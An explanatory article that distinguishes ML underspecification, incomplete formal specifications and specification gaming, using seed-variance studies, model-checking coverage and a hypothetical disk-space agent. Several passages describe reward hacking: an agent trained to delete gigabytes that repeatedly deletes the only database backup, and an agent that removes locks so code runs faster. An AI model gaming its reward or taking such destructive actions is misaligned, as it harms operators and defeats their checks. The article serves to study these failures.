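# Underspecification in machine learning, incomplete formal specifications and specification gaming: how they differ and how to tell which one made an AI agent fail

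## Three ways to pass the stated check and still fail

A specification is a stated account of what a system should do. Engineers use it to guide their work and later to check the finished system. In *Thinking for Programmers*, a lecture for software engineers, Lamport compares it to the blueprint an architect draws before construction begins. The comparison suits ordinary software, but researchers in different fields use the word differently. In formal methods, a specification is a logical formula. In reinforcement learning, it is usually a number that the system learns to maximise. In the rest of machine learning, the nearest equivalent is a test score, though few people there would call it a specification.

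In all of these fields, the stated criterion is whatever check a system has to pass, such as a proof, a reward or a test score. The intended requirement is what the people responsible want from the system, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A system can meet the stated criterion and violate the intended requirement, and researchers have at least three names for ways this happens: ML underspecification, incomplete formal specification and specification gaming.

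### Formulas, scores and rewards

Formal methods is the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to prove things about programs and circuits. A formula states what a program should do, and the program either satisfies it or does not. Lamport's *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs* describes Tony Hoare's notation for such formulas, P{S}Q, where S is a program and P and Q are conditions. The formula is true if, whenever P holds before S runs and S finishes, Q holds afterward.

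A verifier is a program that does this checking mechanically. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier's inputs as a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property. The output is YES or NO, and a NO typically comes with a counterexample, which is a concrete run in which the property fails. A YES is valuable because a proof covers all inputs, while testing tries only finitely many (Lahiri, 2026, *Intent Formalization*). But the proof no longer applies if the real world does something that the model of the environment excludes.

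Nobody has a formula for "this photograph shows a cat". For tasks like that, engineers collect labelled examples and let a training procedure adjust the numbers inside a model until its predictions fit the labels. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong each prediction is, and training looks for a predictor f with a low average loss over the source P from which the examples came:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

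Here X is an input, Y is its correct label, and 𝔼 is the average over examples from P. A model could do well on its training examples by memorising them, so engineers also score it on data kept out of training, which gives the held-out score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats a good held-out score as a kind of contract about the model's average performance on future data from the same source. The contract does not cover data from other sources or how the model arrives at its answers.

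In reinforcement learning the system has no correct labels to copy. It acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, in return. Training shifts its policy, meaning its rule for choosing an action in each situation, towards whatever earned more. If r_t is the reward at step t, training tries to raise the expected total

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

for the policy π. A reward has no built-in line between pass and fail, only more and less, and Seshia and colleagues name this mismatch with the true-or-false formulas of formal methods as something that researchers need to bridge. In practice a line appears anyway, because somebody has to choose a policy to deploy and chooses one with a high enough score.

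### The right system, and the system built right

In an example from *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), someone wants a program that sorts a list. They write a formula that requires the output to be in increasing order, and a verifier proves that their program satisfies it. This doesn't prove that the program sorts, because a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list also satisfies the formula, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The formula should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

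Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the people they are for. The empty-list program passes verification but fails validation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, phrases the two checks as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?"

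The same agenda includes a warning that authors define these terms in non-equivalent ways. For example, in machine learning, D'Amour and colleagues write that a training pipeline "validates" a predictor when it scores the predictor on held-out data. Engineers would call this verification, because the held-out score is the stated criterion. A reader who takes "validates" in the engineers' sense will wrongly believe that someone also checked whether that criterion was the right one.

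Of the two, validation is much harder to automate because, according to Lahiri, the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) add in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that even users often cannot tell in advance. People find it easier to judge a concrete behaviour than to state the general rule behind their judgment, and some requirements seem too obvious to write down until an implementation violates them.

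AI researchers describe this gap as one between the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, and the design specification, which is what the designer actually implements. Misspecification is a mistake that opens such a gap. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini published these terms in 2018, and *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) adopts them. The paper uses "specification" very broadly. For a reinforcement learning system, it includes the training environment and the learning algorithm as well as the reward function.

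Kenton and colleagues define misspecification so broadly that it includes the underspecification D'Amour and colleagues describe, which they count as a failure in situations unlike those in training. This is defensible, because a designer who wanted the model to cope with such situations did fail to build that in. But it suggests that someone specified the wrong thing, when the designer might choose the same labels and loss again.

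*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an older DeepMind paper, classifies failures differently. Each of its small test environments has a performance function that represents the intended behaviour and that the agent never observes. If this function differs from the reward the agent observes, the paper classes the problem as one of specification. If the two functions agree and the agent still does badly, it classes the problem as one of robustness. By that rule, much ML underspecification would be a robustness problem rather than a specification problem.

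### The form they share

Write A for the set of everything that passes the stated criterion, and G for the set of everything that meets the intended requirement. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) has a name for A, the acceptance set: all the implementations for which the verification procedure returns "true". A failure that passes the check is possible whenever

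$$A \not\subseteq G,$$

that is, whenever at least one thing passes and is nevertheless unacceptable. The empty-list program lies in A and outside G. The opposite mismatch, good things that lie outside A, means that the check rejects sound work. Krentsel and colleagues want both mismatches gone before they would call a set of requirements complete, so that A equals G, but only the first lets a bad system through.

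| Notion | Members of the sets | A (what passes) | G (what people want) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML underspecification | Trained models | Models with a held-out score close to the best | Models that behave well in use |
| Incomplete formal specification | Program behaviours | Behaviours that make the formula true | Behaviours that the people responsible would accept |
| Specification gaming | Policies | Policies with a high reward | Policies that serve the purpose of the reward |

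Judged by this form alone, the three failures look like one problem, and the everyday word "underspecified" seems to fit every row. But the condition is so weak that almost any check of a complicated system meets it. Krentsel and colleagues give an exception, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and must output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs. An engineer can write down that whole requirement and prove that the circuit meets it, provided that nobody also cares about the circuit's timing, power consumption or heat tolerance. For anything larger, knowing that something unacceptable *could* have passed explains almost nothing about why it did.

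### One agent, three failures

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a program that uses a learned model to choose and carry out actions, on one of its servers and instructs it to free up disk space. An administrator later finds that the agent has deleted the archive with the only backup of the customer database. This could have happened in at least three different ways.

Perhaps the agent relies on a learned model that classifies files as disposable or not. Engineers trained it on files labelled by administrators, and it classified 98 percent of the held-out files correctly. In all that data, the disposable files were in temporary directories and no other program depended on them, so a model could use either cue and get the same score. The installed model uses location. On this server, somebody had put the backup archive in a temporary directory, although the recovery program depends on it,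 so the model classified the archive as disposable. A second training run, from a different random starting point, would have produced a model with the same score that uses dependence, and the agent would have left the archive alone.

Or perhaps a programmer wrote the clean-up routine by hand, and a verifier proved that it satisfies a formula requiring the agent to confirm that its own account owns a file before deleting it. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) lists a rule much like this among typical specifications for agents. It also shows how little such a rule can cover, using the example of an email agent that reads a message, leaks a password and then sends its reply without breaking any rule about replying to messages. On the company's server, the agent's account also runs the backups, so it owns the backup archive. The routine deleted the archive because the programmer happened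 to have it start with the largest files. If it had started with the oldest logs, it would have freed enough space before reaching the archive, and it would still have satisfied the formula. The proof is valid, but the formula has no condition about backups.

In the remaining history, engineers trained the agent by reinforcement learning on a copy of the server, with a reward for every gigabyte it deleted. Deleting an old log file earned that reward only once, but the agent could earn it every day by deleting the backup archive, because a scheduled job wrote a new archive each night and left the disk as full as before. Policies that deleted the archive each morning therefore outscored policies that cleaned up properly, and training favoured them.

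One could also blame the instruction, which did not mention backups. Task underspecification is missing information in a user's instruction to an agent, and it could occur with any of these histories.

### How the bad one gets picked

The histories differ in why this member of A turned up and not a harmless one.

The learned file-sorter turned out harmful by chance. D'Amour and colleagues argue that a pipeline sensitive only to the held-out score will return an arbitrary one of the predictors that score about equally well. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. For example, x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and 5 and 5 satisfy it no better than 3 and 7. The harmful model had no advantage over the harmless one, so the company could just as easily have ended up with the harmless one.

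When the routine was written by hand, whoever implemented the specification chose between the harmful version and the harmless one, because the verifier returns YES for both. A programmer who thinks about backups will usually stay inside G even if nobody has written G down, which helps explain how an incomplete formula can go unnoticed. Krentsel and colleagues expect less of AI coding agents here, because they often lack the local knowledge that experienced developers use to make up for omissions.

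Specification gaming is different because the unacceptable candidate does better on the stated criterion than acceptable ones do, and the search selects it for that reason. DeepMind's *Specification gaming* (2020) leaves this cause out of its definition. It defines the behaviour as meeting the letter of an objective without the intended result, so on a literal reading the empty-list program would qualify. Krentsel and colleagues include the cause, reserving "reward hacking" for cases in which optimisation selects an implementation because its violation of intent improves the measured result.

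Their example is a race condition, a bug in which the outcome depends on the accidental timing of parallel operations. If the tests fail to expose a race condition in a program, that is only a false acceptance. It is reward hacking if an agent caused the race by removing the locks that prevented it so that the program would run faster, even though the defect could be line-for-line the same in both cases.

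The weakness that a search finds may be in the training environment rather than the reward function. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed scoring rules from flawed training environments, in which the scoring is reasonable but the agent finds a glitch or an omission that lets it bypass the task. It treats the boundary between the two as fuzzy. For example, an engineer could blame the disk-space agent's failure on the reward, which counted deletions when the company wanted free space, or on the copied server, which let the agent delete a backup.

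Accident, implementer and search can also overlap. The implementer who works towards a formula may itself be an optimiser, and then the hand-written routine's history starts to resemble the trained agent's. A company that tries to avoid the gigabyte reward by training a model of its administrators' approval has the file-sorter's problem again. As Krentsel and colleagues observe, a stand-in that has learned from past judgments might match every one of them and still diverge on cases it has not seen. If the company then uses that stand-in as the reward, training will favour policies that reach the cases where the stand-in approves of something the administrators would not.

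## Underspecification in machine learning: many models, one test score

D'Amour and colleagues would call the training procedure behind the disk-space agent's file-sorter underspecified, because it could just as well have produced a harmless model. In the final, 2022 version of their paper, they define a pipeline as the full procedure that engineers follow to train and validate a predictor. They call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance.

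### The set of near-best predictors

Let 𝓕 be the set of all predictors that a pipeline can return. They differ because of choices that the engineers consider unimportant, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. If R_P(f) is again the average loss of a predictor f on the source P of the training data, the near-best predictors are

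$$\mathcal{F}^*_\varepsilon=\Big\{f\in\mathcal{F}\;:\;R_P(f)\le\min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}R_P(g)+\varepsilon\Big\},$$

where ε is a difference in score too small for anyone to care about. Engineers estimate R_P from held-out data. The pipeline is underspecified when this set contains predictors that behave differently in use.

Underspecification in this sense is a property of a training procedure together with its evaluation. Engineers can therefore shrink the set of models that pass without touching the training code, by adding a test that some of them fail. A single trained model cannot be underspecified in this sense, because it is a fixed function with a definite output for every input. The term also does not refer to a vague document, or to a vague instruction to an agent, which is task underspecification. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine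 Learning*, describe a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

Statisticians have studied a closely related set of models, called the Rashomon set. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) traces the idea to Leo Breiman, who pointed out in 2001 that many different models can reach similar error rates. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as every function in a chosen class whose risk is within a margin of the lowest. This includes functions that no training run would find, so a large Rashomon set does not by itself make a pipeline underspecified. The definition in *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) is closer to that of underspecification, because its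 models all share a training set and the loss is an average over validation data.

When members of the set give different predictions for the same case, researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) covers a field where this is common, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. If half of the equally accurate models rate a defendant as high risk and half as low, the rating depends on which model the developers happened to install. The defendant need not be unusual in any way. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) notes that such problems arise even when a model is used on data from the same source as its training data.

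### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a model has to predict a number y from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and in all the available data x₁ = x₂ = y. Then every predictor of the form

$$f_w(x_1,x_2)=w\,x_1+(1-w)\,x_2$$

fits perfectly, whatever the value of w. For an example with both inputs equal to 3, it gives 3w + 3(1 − w) = 3. Held-out data from the same source cannot help, because there too the inputs agree. But at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the prediction is w itself. It is 1 for a predictor that uses only the first input, 0 for one that uses only the second, and 5 for a predictor with w = 5, which fits the data as well as the other two.

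The random starting point alone determines w. Suppose the predictor is ax₁ + bx₂ and is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a and b to reduce the squared error. Since x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, each adjustment changes a and b by the same amount. Training therefore brings a + b to 1 but never alters a − b. A run that starts from a = 0.3 and b = −0.1 ends at 0.7 and 0.3, while a run with another seed that starts from −0.2 and 0.4 ends at 0.2 and 0.8. Both have zero error on all the data, but at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 they predict 0.7 and 0.2.

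Real inputs seldom agree perfectly, and when they differ, the margin ε matters. Suppose that in 1 of every 100 held-out examples x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and the correct answer is 1. The average squared error of f_w is now 0.01(1 − w)², which is 0.0009 for w = 0.7 and 0.0064 for w = 0.2. With a margin of 0.01, the two models count as equivalent, but with a margin of 0.001, only the model with w = 0.7 is kept.

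An epidemic model that D'Amour and colleagues discuss has the same structure. It has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infectious person infects others and the average duration D of the infectious period. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infectious people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine that difference and very little else. If cases grow by about 20 percent a day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 days both fit. With the first pair, 30 percent of the population is infectious at the peak and about 94 percent eventually catch the disease, compared with 4.5 percent and 51 percent with the second. A forecaster who tested both pairs only against more early data would have no reason to prefer either.

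### Stress tests

A held-out score limits how much two models can disagree, but only on data from the same source. If each model errs on a fraction e of the cases, they can disagree on at most 2e of them, because wherever they disagree at least one is wrong. Two file-sorters with 98 percent accuracy can therefore disagree on at most 4 percent of files like the held-out ones, though they can disagree on all files of other kinds.

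Researchers look for such differences with stress tests, which check requirements that the held-out score does not cover. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types. A stratified test breaks performance down by subgroup, for example by patients' skin type. A shifted test measures average performance on data from a different source, such as photographs with added blur. A contrastive test changes something in an individual example that should not matter, such as the gender of a pronoun, and checks whether the prediction changes.

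In each experiment, they ran a pipeline many times with changes that had almost no effect on the held-out score, then compared the resulting models on stress tests. If the results varied widely, the pipeline had not determined the behaviour that the test measured.

For image classification, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Larger models with far more pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) showed a similar pattern. The researchers took one such model, pretrained on 300 million images, and produced 30 versions by varying only the last stage of its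 training. These averaged 86.2 percent on ordinary photographs, and the standard deviation rose from 0.1 points on those photographs to 1.9 on low-contrast versions.

D'Amour and Heller examined a pipeline that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They report that the seed made more difference on images from a camera type absent from the training data than standard validation would suggest. For a pipeline that recognises skin conditions, the seed affected accuracy within particular skin types, although overall accuracy stayed stable. The skin-type result is more awkward for a hospital because the training data already included patients with those skin types.

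The work on health records examined which signals models relied on to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Some useful signals are physiological, such as test results, while others are operational, such as when a doctor ordered a test. Models with similar held-out performance relied on the operational signals to different degrees. A change in a hospital's routine for ordering tests could therefore disturb one model's predictions much more than another's.

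D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with five different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each of the five models (trained it further on a specific task) with 20 different seeds. The resulting 100 models performed similarly on the tasks, but they differed in how far their predictions followed associations between gender and occupation.

The genetics experiment is close to a naturally occurring case of the two-input example. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so within one population several variants can predict a trait about equally well. A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many variants, usually one from each cluster of neighbours. D'Amour and colleagues randomly varied which variant they used from each cluster. The choice hardly mattered in the training population, but it affected how well the scores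 worked for people of other ancestries, in whom the same variants may not occur together.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Between runs they varied the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on held-out sentence pairs, and pairs of models agreed on average on 93.1 percent of the labels.

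The stress test used a dataset that detects the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first. The shortcut works well on ordinary data but fails when subject and object change places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On such pairs, the accuracy of the 100 models ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. Even the best model was far from reliable, so none had fully learned grammar, but they had learned very different amounts of it despite scoring within 1.2 points of one another on ordinary data.

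McCoy and colleagues' suggested explanation is that training can reach many different solutions that fit the data equally well, and small accidents determine which one it reaches. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding that the models that used syntax and those that used the shortcut occupy separate basins, meaning that one kind's weights cannot change gradually into the other's without passing through settings that perform worse.

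Some of this spread may be noise from small test sets. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, separated this noise from real differences in accuracy by training a small image classifier 60,000 times. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the test set. But the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so nearly all of the apparent difference was luck with particular images. This supports the premise of the experiments above, because it means that models with slightly different held-out scores are usually equally accurate on data from the original source.

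Jordan then applied a correction for such noise to 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet. Their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on images from the original source and 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects. Noise therefore doesn't explain the extra spread on unfamiliar data, though the spread was far smaller here than in the BERT experiment. Models with equal average accuracy also disagreed about individual pictures. In the experiment with 60,000 runs, 36 percent of the models classified one picture correctly, and 61 percent classified another correctly.

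### Newer evidence from language models

Recent studies have looked for the same effect in language models, with more mixed results. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On one task, which consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the five models averaged 85 percent and their scores hardly varied, yet two models typically disagreed on about 5 percent of the questions. On several other tasks, accuracy varied by many points between seeds. Those cases show instability rather than underspecification, because an engineer can use the held-out score to find and discard the bad runs.

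Fine-tuning can also change how safely a model behaves. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds and measured how harmful the models' answers were. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. Part of that gap may come from randomness in how a model picks its words. Pretraining seeds may matter more than later ones. Across 150 small models, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating pretraining on the same data changed which harmful prompts a model refused much more than repeating its safety training did.

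Other results suggest more agreement between models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. Larger models may also agree more. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-word probabilities differ between models trained with different seeds. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Later in training, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement was higher on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and words that carry content. Models can therefore agree closely on average and still disagree on the very words that an answer depends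 on.

The clearest contrary case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful material, such as risky financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. If the pipeline left this behaviour undetermined, varying the training should produce some models that learn the narrow task and stay harmless elsewhere. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested this by varying the learning schedule. No meaningfully different solutions appeared, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as the evaluation used more samples. How misaligned a model became depended largely on how well it had learned the narrow task.

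These studies don't establish whether the largest models have the problem. Most of the models studied are small because repeated training is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) cites the cost of fine-tuning as the reason comparisons across seeds are rare for large models. Repeating the pretraining of such a model costs far more.

### When every good model fails alike

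Underspecification is one reason a model can do badly on unfamiliar data. The more familiar reason is a mismatch between training data and use, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. The two-input example can fail this way if x₂ still equals y in all the training data but x₁ now equals y plus some measurement error. Then w = 0 is the single best choice, and every sufficiently long training run will approach it. If x₂ stops tracking y once the model is in use, the models from all these runs will fail, and only a predictor with a worse held-out score would have done better.

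ML underspecification involves no such conflict. An acceptable predictor is among the near-best ones, and the pipeline could have returned it without lowering the score. Goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns an unintended goal that fits its training feedback, can arise in a similar way when the feedback fits two goals equally well.

The two kinds of failure often occur in the same experiment. The 50 ResNets lost 56 points of accuracy on average when the photographs were heavily pixelated, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between models. Most of the loss was common to all of them, so choosing the best seed would have recovered little of it. The 100 BERT models, which differed so much on swapped subjects and objects, were almost uniformly wrong about passives. They scored between 0 and 4 percent on questions such as whether "the senators were helped by the managers" implies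 that the senators helped the managers. In the harmfulness experiments, fine-tuning made the models worse in every case, and the seed affected how much.

However, uniform failure does not always mean that the data favoured the bad solution. If we add a slight penalty on a² + b², a common way to keep weights small, to the earlier case where both inputs always equal y, every run ends very close to a = b = 0.5 and predicts about 0.5 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. If the correct answer there is 1, the penalty has made all the runs wrong in the same way, although the data never favoured their solution over the right one. Ganesh and colleagues call choices like this conventional, meaning that developers make them out of habit or convenience without knowing their effect, and warn that such choices make models from different developers behave alike. Whether the pipeline counts as underspecified then depends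 on whether we treat the penalty as a choice that could have been different. Seeds are the easiest thing to vary, but in the kidney study D'Amour and colleagues also varied the type of recurrent network.

### Is every pipeline underspecified?

A sceptic can object that the definition is too broad. Infinitely many functions agree on any finite set of test cases and differ elsewhere. Every pipeline flexible enough to be useful will leave some behaviour undetermined, so calling one underspecified seems to add no information.

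D'Amour and colleagues answer that what matters is variation along the dimensions an application cares about. Ganesh and colleagues agree that sets of equally good models "only matter in context", and they build the context into their definition. Two models h₁ and h₂ exhibit multiplicity if they are close on every performance measure that the developers use to choose between models, yet far apart on some further measure M:

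$$\delta^{P}_i(h_1,h_2)\le\varepsilon^{P}_i\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta^{M}(h_1,h_2)>\varepsilon^{M}.$$

Here each δ is the difference between the models on one measure, and each ε is the largest difference on that measure that the developers would disregard. Someone has to name M and set a threshold for it, which makes the claim falsifiable. For example, the accuracy of the 50 ResNets had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on heavily pixelated photographs but only 0.3 on brightened ones. An engineer who accepts differences of two points would call the pipeline underspecified for pixelated photographs and adequately specified for brightened ones.

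This reply seems right to me as far as the definition goes, but it leaves the harder part of the work undone.

Researchers have to think of M before they can test for it. McCoy's team found the spread on sentences with swapped subjects and objects because they already suspected that models were relying on shared words. D'Amour and Heller expect stress tests to need repeated revision, since the requirements and the world in which people use a model keep changing.

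Once developers have named the further measure, they can use it to choose among equally accurate models. Ganesh and colleagues describe work that does this to find models that are fairer, simpler or easier to explain. They also describe the risk that a developer will search for a model that satisfies a fairness metric without being fair. The developer has then selected the bad model for its score, rather than getting it by chance from the random seed.

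## Incomplete formal specifications: a valid proof that leaves something out

The disk-space agent's hand-written clean-up routine deleted the backup archive without violating its formula, which had no condition about backups. Such a formula is incomplete. Let φ₁, …, φₙ be the properties that somebody wrote down, and let G again be the set of behaviours that the people responsible would accept. If the specification is incomplete, then

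$$\exists\, b:\quad b\models\varphi_1\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi_n\quad\text{and}\quad b\notin G,$$

so at least one behaviour b has every written property and violates an intended one. The repair is to add the missing property. A specification can also be plainly wrong, meaning that it rules out the behaviour people want, and then no addition will help.

A formula is incomplete if it leaves out part of the intended requirement, whatever the program does. The formula for the clean-up routine would have been just as incomplete if the routine had started with the oldest logs and never reached the archive.

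The newsletter article *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) gives the example of a function called inc that should add one to a number but subtracts one. The only formal statement about it is its type, which specifies that it takes an integer and returns an integer, and the compiler proves this automatically. A more realistic case is leftpad, a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. Programmers have published machine-checked proofs that the output has the right number of characters, but users want text that lines up on a screen. Some Hebrew letters carry marks that a computer may count as extra characters although they take up no extra width, so the padded text can have the right number of characters and still be too narrow on the screen.

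### What incompleteness is not

"Incomplete" has a different, more famous meaning in logic. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem states that in any consistent system that covers basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, some statements about numbers can be neither proved nor refuted. The theorem limits what axioms can prove, whereas the property missing from a specification may be very easy to prove. Adding one condition completes the sorting formula that an empty list satisfies, but adding an axiom to one of Gödel's systems produces a system with unprovable statements of its own.

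A false assumption about the environment is a different problem. Most proofs have the form "if assumptions E hold, the program has property φ". Binary search, which finds an item by repeatedly halving a list, works only if the list is sorted. On an unsorted list it can miss the item. The proof is still valid, but it does not apply. An engineer investigating a failure can therefore check whether every stated assumption held at the time. If they all held and the proof is sound, the specification left something out.

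The line between a wrong property and a broken assumption can be unclear. Programmers proved binary search correct for integers of unlimited size, but many programming languages limit the size of integers, so a large enough sum overflows. Computer Things classes this as a wrong property but grants that one could equally call it a broken assumption.

Deliberate looseness is the hardest of these to recognise because it looks exactly like an omission in the written formula. Suppose a formula requires a program to sort customers by age. If two customers are both 40, either may come first. The formula is merely loose if nobody cares about the order of ties, but it is incomplete if another program relies on customers of the same age staying in alphabetical order.

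Specifiers want loose specifications because looseness leaves implementers free to choose. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a problem in which a program must sort every third element of a list and leave the others where they are. The paper's formula specifies how the output must relate to the input, but not which algorithm to use.

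For the same reason, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* (2001), criticise an earlier test of completeness as too strict. That test constructs a tableau, a system with every behaviour that the specification formula allows, and compares it with the actual design. The formula passes only if the design has all of those behaviours too, but Chockler and colleagues want specifications to be much more abstract than the systems they describe.

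### Looking for omissions by changing the design

Specifiers can look for omissions by testing whether each part of a formula, and each part of a design, affected the proof. *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* (Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, 2003) describes two such checks for a model checker, a verifier that explores every state a design can reach.

The simpler check looks for vacuity, where a formula is true for an uninteresting reason. For example, "every request is eventually granted" is true of a design in which nobody ever sends a request. To detect this, the checker replaces part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. With "false" in place of "eventually granted", the formula forbids requests. If the design still satisfies it, the original proof did not depend on the part about granting.

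The other check measures coverage. It makes a small change to the design, called a mutation, and runs the model checker again. Chockler and colleagues illustrate both checks with a design that grants access to two users and satisfies the formula

$$G(\mathit{grant1}\rightarrow F\,\mathit{grant2}).$$

G means "at all times" and F means "now or at some later time", so whenever user 1 has a grant, user 2 must have one then or later. The design has five states, w0 to w4. User 1 has a grant in w1, and user 2 has one in w2 and in w4. Every run that passes through w1 later reaches w4, and every run that passes through w2 also passes through w4.

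The formula covers w4 because it becomes false if we switch off the grant there. User 1 could then receive a grant without user 2 receiving one afterwards.

If we switch off the grant in w1, the formula stays true, but only vacuously, because user 1 now never receives a grant. Chockler and colleagues therefore count w1 as covered too. Removing w1 altogether has the same result. This second kind of coverage is essential for removals, because a formula that every run must satisfy can't become false when some of the runs disappear.

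Switching *on* a grant for user 2 in w0 also makes the formula vacuous. User 2 then keeps receiving grants whether or not user 1 has had one.

Finally, the formula stays true and non-vacuous if we switch off the grant in w2 or remove w2, so w2 is uncovered. In runs that pass through w2, user 2 receives two grants after user 1 has received at most one, and the formula neither requires nor forbids this. Perhaps the designer meant each grant to user 1 to lead to exactly one grant to user 2 but didn't specify it. The extra grant could also be redundant, or a harmless choice that the specification rightly leaves open. The check locates the uncovered state, but a person has to decide which explanation applies.

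*MutDafny* (Amaral and Mendes, 2025) applies the same idea to ordinary programs written in Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier. Its tool has 40 ways of introducing small faults into a program, and it flags each faulty version that still verifies. Amaral and Mendes ran it on 794 real programs, examined some of the flagged cases by hand, and found five weak specifications, or about one for every 241 lines of code.

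A surviving mutant only suggests a gap in the specification, because the changed program may behave exactly like the original. *DafnyCert* (2026) therefore adds a search for an input on which the two programs give different outputs. But that difference may not matter to anyone. Ji, in *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, uses the project's own test suite to infer whether a gap is intentional. This is plausible, since a test that fails on the changed program suggests that somebody cared about the difference. The method helped confirm 13 blind spots in the specification of one open-source project and 21 in another.

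### Why full coverage does not prove completeness

Chockler and colleagues call coverage a heuristic and write that "no single measure can be absolute". One reason is that the result depends on which changes the tool tries. For *DafnyCert*, two researchers read the specifications of the programs for which MutDafny had found no surviving mutant. They still found behaviour that the specifications left unconstrained, and wrote nine new kinds of mutation to expose it.

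Mutation also works only on code that exists. If the designer of the disk-space agent never thought about backups, the program has no line about backups for a tool to change. The specification is then likely to omit backups too, because, as Chockler and colleagues point out, the designer often writes the specification.

Finally, suppose someone specifies the faulty function inc with the formula inc(x) = x − 1. Any mutation that alters an output makes this formula false, so its coverage is perfect, yet the function still subtracts when users want it to add. Coverage compares a formula with a design, but whether a specification is complete depends on what people want, and neither the formula nor the design contains that information.

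### Too weak and too strong in one contract

Specifications of single functions usually consist of a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output, as in Hoare's notation. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, show how both can be faulty at once. Their example is changeCase, a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this contract for it, which the verifier accepted:

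$$P:\ \texttt{'A'}\le c\le \texttt{'z'}\qquad\qquad Q:\ \text{if } \texttt{'a'}\le c\le \texttt{'z'},\ \text{then } \texttt{'A'}\le \mathit{result}\le \texttt{'Z'}$$

The postcondition is too weak. It accepts any capital letter, even "Q", as the result for "a", and any result when the input is a capital letter. The method also handles characters such as "+" and "~" correctly, but the precondition is too strong and excludes them because their codes fall outside the range from "A" to "z".

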